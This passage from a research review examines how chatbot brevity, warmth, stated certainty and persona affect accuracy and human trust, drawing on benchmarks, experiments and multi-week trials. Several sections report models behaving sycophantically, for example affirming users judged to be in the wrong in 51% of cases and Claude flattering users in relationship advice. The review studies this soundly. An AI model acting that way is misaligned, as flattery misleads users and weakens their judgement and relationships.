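The user's tone can also affect accuracy. In a separate part of the benchmark, models had to reject pseudoscience, conspiracy theories and urban legends. Ten of the 17 models were less accurate, by up to 15%, when the user sounded confident ("I firmly believe that...") than when they sounded unsure.

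The 2025 paper left out reasoning models, which work through a problem in separate text before they reply. Giskard added them in December 2025, along with newer systems such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that these three were little or no better at resisting hallucination than models from 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at rejecting a false claim when the user stated it openly, but they had no statistical advantage when the falsehood was a subtle assumption in the question, the kind that brief answers tend to leave uncorrected. The update doesn't compare brief and neutral instructions, so it can't show whether brevity still does as much harm.

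### When shorter answers are more accurate

Brevity can also help. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, gave 31 models 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of the problems. Hakim suspected that writing at length led the large models away from the right answer, and tested this by limiting maths answers to under 50 words and reading-comprehension answers to under 10.

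On those 115 problems, the limit cut the large models' median response from 197 tokens to 78 and raised their accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. On the maths and science problems, the large models became more accurate than the small ones.

The 26-point gain probably overstates the benefit of brevity. Hakim chose the problems because large models had done badly on them with the standard prompt. Some of those failures must have depended on the prompt's exact wording, so almost any rewording would have fixed some of them. A fairer test would have included a reworded prompt with no length limit, or applied the limit to the other 1,370 problems too. Hakim calls the reduction in the gap between large and small models an upper bound, partly because the large models in this experiment were especially prone to the problem.

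Brevity didn't help the large models catch up on reading comprehension, where the gap grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim suggests that the extra words are needed because these questions require a model to connect several sentences of a passage. When the models had to give only the final answer, accuracy fell in both groups.

That last result shows why it is necessary to distinguish the length of the visible answer from the length of the reasoning. A model without a separate reasoning stage reasons in the answer itself, so a tight word limit can cut reasoning along with padding. A reasoning model can reason at length where the user doesn't see it and then reply in ten words. Neither Hakim nor the first Phare study varied the two lengths independently, so their results can't be used to predict how well a reasoning model would do if it reasoned at length and answered briefly.

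Hidden reasoning could let a model complete a calculation despite a word limit on its answer. But a correction has to appear in the answer itself, because otherwise the user won't learn of the mistake.

### Why concise training and brief instructions had different effects

The cold models learned to be concise and kept their accuracy, while most of the models in Phare did worse when told to be brief. This is probably partly because the models had to do different things in the two studies.

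Suppose someone asks, "How long should I tilt my head back to stop a nosebleed?" The question contains a mistake, because the person should lean forward. The table shows three invented answers.

| Style | Answer | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | Oh no, I hope you're all right! It's best not to tilt your head back, because blood can run down your throat. Instead, lean forward and gently pinch the soft part of your nose for 10 to 15 minutes. You've got this! | 42 |
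| Cold | Do not tilt your head back, because blood can run down your throat. Lean forward and pinch the soft part of your nose for 10 to 15 minutes. | 28 |
| No more than five words | 10 to 15 minutes. | 4 |

The cold answer uses a third fewer words but keeps all the medical advice. The shortest answer gives the right length of time for pinching the nose, but the five-word limit leaves no room to also tell the person not to tilt their head back. A model could instead say "Don't. Lean forward and pinch." That would be better advice, but it leaves out how long to pinch, which is what the person asked. A model that tries to answer the question as asked may well choose the number.

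Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o to "Preserve all factual details and technical accuracy" when it wrote the cold training answers, so their cold models learned from short text that kept the facts. Phare told models to use few words but did not tell them what to keep.

The questions differed too. Most of those in the *Nature* study have a short correct answer, such as a name or a diagnosis, and even a conspiracy theory can often be dismissed with a plain "no". Many of Phare's questions can't be answered correctly as asked, so the model has to challenge them. Differences between the models are a less likely explanation, because GPT-4o was tested in both studies. Its accuracy stayed roughly the same after cold training, but it was significantly worse at resisting satire when told to be brief.

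This account fits the results, but neither study tested it directly. Researchers could test it by giving Phare's questions to the cold models, or by adding a line to Phare's brief prompts instructing the model to correct any mistake in the question first. If that line restored most of the lost accuracy, developers could keep their chatbots' answers short except for an occasional extra sentence.

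## Experiments on readers: length, expressed certainty and warmth

A wrong answer does harm only if someone believes it or acts on it, and tests on models can't measure whether people do. To find out whether style affects belief, researchers show people answers that differ in length, wording or tone, and record how much people trust or follow them. In most of these experiments, researchers assign the styles at random, so they can attribute a difference in response to the style rather than to the kind of person who prefers it.

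### Length and stated certainty

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed experiments on length and certainty, with 301 participants in the United States. Each participant read an AI model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. The estimates measure trust in individual answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answers after reading the model's, which measures reliance.

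The researchers compared people's confidence in the model's answers with the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Participants never saw these probabilities and judged from the wording alone.

One measure was expected calibration error. It groups answers by how confident someone was in them, takes the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight:

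**calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|**

Suppose someone gives each of ten answers a 90% chance of being right, and six are right. They give each of another ten a 60% chance, and five are right. Their estimates are too high by 30 and 10 points, which average to a calibration error of 0.20. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's.

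The other measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. If someone rates two right answers at 90% and 60%, and two wrong ones at 80% and 50%, the right answer has the higher rating in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's AUC and people's.

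To measure both gaps, 122 of the participants read explanations in each model's usual style. The table gives the AUC scores.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people reading the explanations did only slightly better than guessing. The readers' calibration error was also much larger than the models'. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the readers' error was about 0.29, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable did no better than the rest.

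Most of the calibration error on the multiple-choice questions came from overconfidence, some of which may be due to the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that spread the models' confidence roughly evenly, so many were hard, and the models got only 50–55% right. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been too confident whatever the style. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap, because AUC doesn't depend on how many answers are right.

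The other 179 participants read answers in nine styles, which combined three levels of certainty with three lengths. Each answer began with a statement that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the level of certainty.

Stated certainty strongly affected participants' confidence with all three models. Participants were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and more confident in short ones than in the nine-word version. The Bayes factors for these two comparisons, which measure how much better the data fit an effect than no effect, were 25 and over 100. Longer explanations didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 for long explanations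 and 0.57 for the shortest version, and the evidence favoured no real difference.

Comparing long with short explanations is the fairer test of length, because the nine-word version gave no reasons. Having more confidence in an answer that comes with reasons can be sensible if the reader can check them, but most of these participants lacked the knowledge to do so. One short explanation expressed certainty about a correct answer to a question about two colliding carts, but justified the answer with the false claim that velocity is conserved in collisions.

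### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording reflected its confidence. Their rule uses two confidence thresholds to choose the wording. With thresholds of 40% and 70%, for example, the model would begin with "I am not sure" at 30% confidence, "I am somewhat sure" at 55% and "I am sure" at 90%.

They tested the rule on judgements they had already collected. For each question, they kept only the judgements of participants who happened to see the matching wording, which should be about a third of them. For all three models, both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap were narrower in this subset than with the models' usual explanations, though people's calibration error generally remained higher than the model's. The result is promising, but it is a simulation. Readers who always saw matched wording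 might learn to take it more seriously or stop noticing it.

The matched wording didn't make participants' own answers more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Readers can't learn the right answer from a warning that the model's answer may be wrong, but outside an experiment the warning might prompt them to look it up.

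Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested many more phrases in a simulated trivia task that used no real model answers. For each phrase, they measured how often people relied on the answer it introduced.

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
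| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase probably received about 25 judgements. The difference between 88% and 96% would then be only two judgements, but the difference between 4% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance.

Such a strong effect is useful only if the model expresses doubt about the answers it gets wrong. The assistant in the first section's worked example got 80 of 100 questions right. If it introduced every answer with "I'm sure it's", readers who responded as in the table would accept about 70 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If it always said "I'm not sure, maybe it's", they would accept about three right answers and one wrong one, which is almost no overreliance but a great deal of underreliance. If it used the confident phrase for all the right answers and the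 doubtful one for all the wrong ones, they would accept about 70 right answers and one wrong one. A real model would do worse, because its confidence only partly separates right answers from wrong ones.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested how expressions of uncertainty affected people's trust in, and reliance on, a search engine built on a language model. Participants answered medical questions and could consult other sources. According to *Personalized to Persuade*, first-person expressions of uncertainty made people less willing to trust the system, and they agreed with its answers less often. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) report in *The Decision to Verify* that web searches reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but that people with the AI were still less accurate overall than people without it.

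### Warm chatbots and wrong answers

Yazan and colleagues tested warmth in an experiment with 199 participants. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which was either warm or neutral throughout. The chatbot answered three questions correctly and three incorrectly. To make the warm answers, the researchers had the chatbot rewrite the neutral ones with emojis and emotional words. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

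One question was which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot answered a mosquito. Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. The researchers measured reliance by whether participants chose the same answer as the chatbot.

When the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to agree with the warm version than with the neutral one. Their odds of agreeing were about twice as high (a log-odds difference of 0.72, p = 0.03), so someone who would accept the neutral version's wrong answers half the time would accept the warm version's about two-thirds of the time. This is the most direct evidence so far that friendly wording can increase overreliance.

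Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the difference was almost as large when the chatbot was right, at 0.66, and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). So it seems more likely that warmth made people slightly more willing to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. The estimate for right and wrong answers together was 0.47 (p = 0.077), which is also inconclusive.

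Warmth had no significant effect on participants' accuracy, even on the questions the chatbot got wrong. This is compatible with the rise in agreement because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

Another problem is that the estimate of 0.72 comes from a statistical model that adjusts for several factors, including participants' confidence, how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot, and their general trust in chatbots. Participants reported all of these after seeing the chatbot's answers, so warmth may have influenced them. If it did, adjusting for them could have made the effect of warmth look larger or smaller than it was. A plain comparison of the two groups would be easier to interpret.

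Warmth didn't change whether people checked the answers. That depended mostly on the person, as 82 participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. Only seven mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided what to believe, and four of those saw it as a drawback. Yazan and colleagues take this to mean that warmth influences people without their noticing. It could equally mean the effect was small, since participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one.

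### Warmth combined with tailoring

The same three researchers got a different result in *Personalized to Persuade*. They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

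The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone, but in four styles. Its tone was either neutral or warm, and the warm tone included greetings, praise and emojis. Its explanations were either plain or tailored to the participant with analogies from their job, studies or hobbies.

The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on the 100-point scale. With both, it was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Praise and personal references may have struck people as attempts to win them over, though the experiment didn't test this. Tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for length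 and readability.

Style had no detectable effect on what people decided. Among participants who had approved the budget at first, 54–60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the assistant's style. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it, so the arguments themselves were probably persuasive. However, the experiment had no group without an assistant, so it is unclear how many people would have changed their minds just from being asked twice. Neither warmth nor tailoring significantly changed people's trust in the assistant.

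The two experiments measured different kinds of reliance. In the first, participants were looking for a correct answer and often had conflicting sources, which might have made a friendly tone more influential. In the second, neither the experts nor the assistant had a correct answer, so following the assistant couldn't count as overreliance. Together, the experiments are modest evidence that warmth can increase agreement with wrong factual answers, and good evidence that a neutral chatbot can be very persuasive.

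A persona might also affect reliance by changing what people think a chatbot is. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people five-minute videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models had capacities such as intentions. In a follow-up with 604 participants, people who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. This experiment varied only how the models were introduced, so it didn't directly test the effect of answer style.

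### Flattering advice

Sycophancy has produced larger and more consistent effects than warmth. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on advice about personal conflicts with 2,405 participants in the United States. They had first tested 11 AI models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. In every post they used, the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

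In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes, without knowing how the community had voted. They then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the community. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Cheng and colleagues had set up the chatbot either to affirm people about as often as leading commercial models do or not to do so.

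Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after sycophantic advice than after non-sycophantic advice.

| Experiment | Participants | In the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
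| Imagined dispute, advice attributed to AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had firm views of the dispute, but were still substantial for a single conversation.

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the article under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that quality ratings were 9% higher in both the imagined disputes and the live chat. If ordinary users respond the same way, training on their ratings will tend to make models more sycophantic.

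The first experiment also tested warmth separately from sycophancy. Half of the sycophantic replies and half of the non-sycophantic ones sounded warm and human, and the rest sounded neutral and machine-like. People responded to whether the reply took their side, but its tone had no significant effect on how right they felt or on their willingness to make amends, either by itself or in combination with sycophancy. This suggests that developers would do little good by making a sycophantic model sound less warm, and that a model could disagree kindly without weakening its message.

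Telling participants the advice came from a person rather than an AI made no significant difference to these judgements either. But sycophantic advice had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. They felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends, apparently because trust made them more open to bad advice.

These experiments compared advice that took the participant's side with advice that didn't, and had no group without advice. They therefore can't show how much of the difference arose because the sycophantic replies made people surer of themselves, and how much because the other replies made them less sure. In the live chats, no outsider had judged who was in the wrong, so participants who felt more in the right weren't necessarily mistaken. Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to apologise but didn't follow up to see whether participants apologised.

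### Clear answers and persuasive explanations

People may also trust an answer because it is clear or detailed, even when a better one is available. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked 21 online workers to compare pairs of answers to 30 questions and choose the one they trusted more. One answer in each pair was better because it drew on relevant sources or covered more of the topic. The workers trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons.

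Participants then saw the same pairs of answers with a note about each answer, such as a list of supporting passages or a warning that the answer had no traceable origin. With the notes, they trusted the better answer more in 165 of 300 comparisons. In 69 cases, they switched from preferring the worse answer to preferring the better one.

In their comments, the workers often said they had first chosen an answer because it was clearer, gave specific examples or offered practical steps. One worker praised a weaker answer for its "practical, named resources". Some ignored citations on questions of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

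This study measured stated trust, not reliance, and it gives only weak evidence about style. Łajewska and Balog varied the quality of the answers but didn't control their clarity or detail, so the comments are the only evidence that those qualities mattered. A lower-quality answer wasn't necessarily false. Some came from the model's own knowledge without sources, and readers couldn't see that until the notes appeared. Workers could also say that they trusted both answers equally, so some of the other 216 comparisons were ties rather than preferences for the worse answer. Six workers completed the whole set of questions and supplied 180 of the 300 judgements.

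Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied the wording of explanations and measured reliance. Each of the 320 participants made 20 predictions, either about whether students would pass a class or about whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 67–76% of the time. One group saw only this, while the others also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were roughly similar in length.

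Explanations didn't significantly change how often participants were right. They affected how often people followed the AI, though the type of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. A mildly persuasive explanation had a similar but less certain effect, and an extremely persuasive one had a smaller effect, perhaps because people found it overdone.

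Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at the AI's right and wrong predictions. Much of the extra reliance was on the wrong ones, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. About 30% of participants who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31% of those given a neutral explanation and 23% and 24% of those given the two persuasive kinds, though the lower figures for persuasive explanations could be due to chance.

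Marusich and colleagues found that the type of explanation had no substantial effect on confidence calibration. They were testing whether people were more often right when they felt surer, which is closer to what Steyvers and colleagues call discrimination. The result is therefore compatible with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations made people too confident, because an explanation that made everyone a little surer about everything would leave the relationship between confidence and accuracy unchanged. In both studies, more explanation didn't help people tell which answers to believe.

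Marusich and colleagues also told participants after each choice whether it was right. Over twenty rounds, participants could have learned not to be impressed by a fluent explanation. Chatbot users seldom find out so quickly whether they were right, so persuasive wording might affect them more.

### What short tasks with paid participants can measure

The main advantage of these experiments is that researchers control the chatbot's answers. Yazan and colleagues knew which answers were wrong and could give the same wrong answer in two tones. Records of ordinary conversations rarely allow that, and an important reason is that people choose their own chatbots and settings.

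Very little depended on participants' answers in these experiments. Yazan and colleagues paid £0.10 per question on top of an hourly rate, and the flood barriers in their other experiment were fictional. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine has more reason to check what a chatbot tells them, but may also be worried and find a reassuring tone harder to resist. Low stakes could therefore make the measured effects too large or too small.

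The participants weren't typical of all users either. Most were paid to take part through online platforms, in English. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants also had to install software that tracked their browsing, and most people who started the survey gave up at that point. Those who remained may have been unusually trusting or comfortable with technology.

The tasks were also brief. Most participants read a set of answers or held one conversation with a chatbot they had never used before. Users may be charmed by "Amazing question!" at first but irritated after seeing it dozens of times. Over time, they might also learn that a chatbot's confidence means little, or grow attached to it and stop checking its answers, neither of which could happen in 20 minutes.

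The harm a warmer tone does also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose the tone leads someone to accept ten more of every 100 answers, without making them any better or worse at spotting errors. If half the chatbot's answers are wrong, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, about five of the ten extra answers will be wrong, and the user is relying on the chatbot too much. If only one in 20 is wrong, nine or ten of the extra answers will usually be right, and the change mostly corrects the user's earlier underreliance. An experiment with many wrong answers can efficiently test whether tone affects agreement, but estimating the harm also requires knowing how often the chatbot is wrong in ordinary use. Measuring this in the neutral version alone isn't enough, because training a model to be warmer can raise its error rate.

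## Trials lasting weeks and records of real conversations

In single-session experiments, a warm tone made people somewhat more likely to accept a wrong answer, and flattery made them trust a chatbot more. Those effects might fade as people get used to a chatbot's manner, or grow as they become attached to the chatbot. To find out, researchers have run trials lasting weeks and studied records of conversations people had for their own purposes.

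### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 participants. The researchers asked everyone to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. A third typed to the chatbot, which kept its default style. The rest spoke to one of two voice versions, which differed only in their system prompts. One prompt told the model to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", to express feelings openly and to reflect the user's emotions. The other told it to be "formal, composed, and efficient" and to keep a neutral tone whatever the user felt.

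Participants answered questionnaires on loneliness, time with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as failed attempts to cut down. The table shows point differences in final scores, adjusted for starting scores, age and gender. The first two columns of figures compare people who spent equal time with the chatbot. The last column shows the difference associated with one standard deviation more daily use.

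| Outcome (scale) | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | More daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

The comparison between the neutral and engaging voices is the best test of persona, and their results differ by at most 0.04 points. Among heavier users, those using the neutral voice socialised slightly less and had slightly more problematic use than those using text. Fang and colleagues suggest that the neutral voice's coldness may have contributed, since it failed to offer support in about 13% of its messages, compared with 8% for the engaging voice.

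Participants who used the chatbot more scored worse on all four measures. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and one participant averaged nearly 28. The researchers didn't control how long people talked, so heavy use may have made people more dependent, or people who were becoming dependent may have used the chatbot more. Adjusting for time also hides any harm a persona does by keeping people talking. That effect was probably small here, since participants spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 5.6 with the neutral one.

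Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people lonelier. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 completed it, and the researchers excluded anyone who missed three days in a row. The results may therefore leave out people who found their assigned persona tiresome.

Participants who trusted the chatbot more at the end of the trial were also more emotionally dependent on it. But emotional dependence is different from overreliance, and the trial didn't record whether participants believed wrong answers.

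*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's companion analysis, used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million real conversations. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode almost never showed a given cue, such as seeking support or expressing affection. The cues appeared regularly in the top tenth, and in over half of conversations for a few people, so an average across all users would hide this group.

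### Varying how strongly a model seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested five strengths of one persona. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with Llama 3.1 70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used activation steering to set the persona's strength on a scale from −1 to +1. At −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it was unchanged, and at +1 it joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have lived experience and professed interest in the user. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy.

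The table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two relationship-avoiding ones. Each result is either an average over the trial or a measurement at its end, and all the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Participants' rating | Difference, in points |
|---|---|
| The model is engaging | +7.4 |
| The model is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 |
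| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The relationship-seeking persona became less appealing over time. Participants found it 11 points more engaging than the cold persona in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The gap narrowed partly because they came to like the cold persona more. Developers who train on votes about single answers are therefore measuring the relationship-seeking persona's appeal when it is near its highest.

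Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose in every group, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions, though most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. After the last session, 44% of participants chose to spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the model rather than stop. This share was highest at the moderate setting of +0.5 but was also raised at the coldest setting, so on average the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions did not differ significantly. Users publicly expressed similar sadness when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

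Most of the other effects also peaked at +0.5, perhaps because people found the strongest version (+1) overdone. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial and open models on the same behaviour and placed the median 2025 release at about +0.28. Ordinary chatbots may therefore be fairly close to the strength that had the most effect.

The relationship-seeking persona had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of about a twentieth of a standard deviation either way, so a sizeable average benefit or harm is unlikely. Participants felt slightly better right after talking to it, but this improvement shrank over the month.

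The reliance score combined two statements, one about wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and one about having used its information or acted on its advice. The 2.7-point increase is small and only just statistically significant, and nobody checked whether the advice was good. Warmth may not explain the whole increase, because participants with a friendlier model probably also had a more sycophantic one. In separate tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% as the steering setting went from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used.

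Kirk and colleagues found clear effects on attachment while Fang and colleagues found almost none, perhaps partly because they asked different questions. Fang and colleagues' dependence scale includes feeling "unbearable emptiness" when the chatbot distances itself, and participants averaged only 1.45 out of 5 on the scale after the first week. Many more people can agree that they feel a little sad when a week's conversations end. Steering is also harder to undo than a system prompt. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, prompted models changed by about 4 points on a 10-point scale and steered models by less than 0.25.

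### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 participants in the United States. Participants either discussed personal matters with one of three versions of a chatbot every other day or had no AI conversations. One version affirmed the user's views, one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one challenged the user. All three had the same instructions on tone and formatting, to separate agreement from tone.

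Participants who used the sycophantic version felt more understood than those who used the neutral one, and this difference grew over the three weeks. They also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice throughout the trial. Most people still preferred to ask friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

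The sycophantic version made people surer of their views than the challenging one did, but not significantly surer than the neutral one. Some of the large difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments may therefore have come from disagreement making people less sure, rather than flattery making them surer. But the two studies asked about different things, and Cheng and colleagues' participants were judging their own part in a dispute.

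In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Users' views of a model can change over time for reasons that have little to do with how it behaves. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day trial by Google DeepMind, 992 people sought relationship advice from a model that either had or lacked personal information about them. How close they felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A company that tracked users before and after introducing a new persona could easily mistake growing familiarity for an effect of the persona.

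### How often Claude is sycophantic in ordinary use

These trials show the effects sycophancy can have, but not how often users encounter it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates this frequency for one company's models. Anthropic sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. An automated classifier then identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job.

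Another Claude model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It rated Claude sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 38% for conversations about spirituality and 25% for those about relationships. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03, out of 0.09).

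In one common pattern, Claude agreed that a user's partner or friend was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In another, it helped users read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. (These rates imply an overall figure of about 10%, so they may come from a slightly different set of conversations.) Users pushed back more often about relationships than about other subjects, which may explain a little of the higher rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships.

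The 9% figure depends heavily on the grader. Anthropic's staff checked only a small number of ratings by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges, including an earlier Claude model, chose flattering answers more often than people did, so a Claude grader might overlook some flattery. Clear criteria should reduce this problem. The grader also has only the user's account of a quarrel, so it can flag a verdict from Claude as overconfident without establishing whether the verdict was right.

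The figure also can't be compared with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found, because they used only disputes in which other people thought the writer was in the wrong. Many people who ask Claude for guidance have a sensible plan, and agreeing with them isn't sycophantic.

Anthropic used the patterns it found to write training scenarios for later models. In a test where models continued old conversations in which Claude had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the drop came from the new scenarios, because the two models also differ in many other ways.

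### When users question an answer

Biswas and Lin studied users' replies rather than the model's behaviour. They collected 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations people had posted publicly, and WildChat, whose users had agreed to share theirs.

A language model, Qwen3-30B, labelled each user's reply to a chatbot's answer. Replies such as "What is your source?" counted as checking, replies such as "The notice says Monday" counted as challenging, and continuing without doing either counted as accepting. About a quarter of the answer-reply pairs did not fit these categories, for instance because the answer contained no claim to check. In the remaining 368,644 pairs, users checked or challenged 28.7% of answers. One person reviewed 200 of the model's labels of each kind and agreed with 89% of the checking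 labels and 92% of the challenging ones. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed, or whether a second reviewer would have agreed with the first.

Biswas and Lin mostly used lists of phrases to find features of the answers, such as expressions of doubt or appeals to "research" and "experts". Such appeals appeared in 31.9% of answers, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Many answers therefore seemed to have sources but gave the user no link to open, although some platforms' links may have been lost when the conversations were saved.

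Style cues only weakly predicted what users did next. After an answer that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. These estimates adjust for the topic, the model, the length of the answer and other factors. Predicting the user's response from the answer's features gave an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Using the opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation gave a slightly higher AUC of 0.59.

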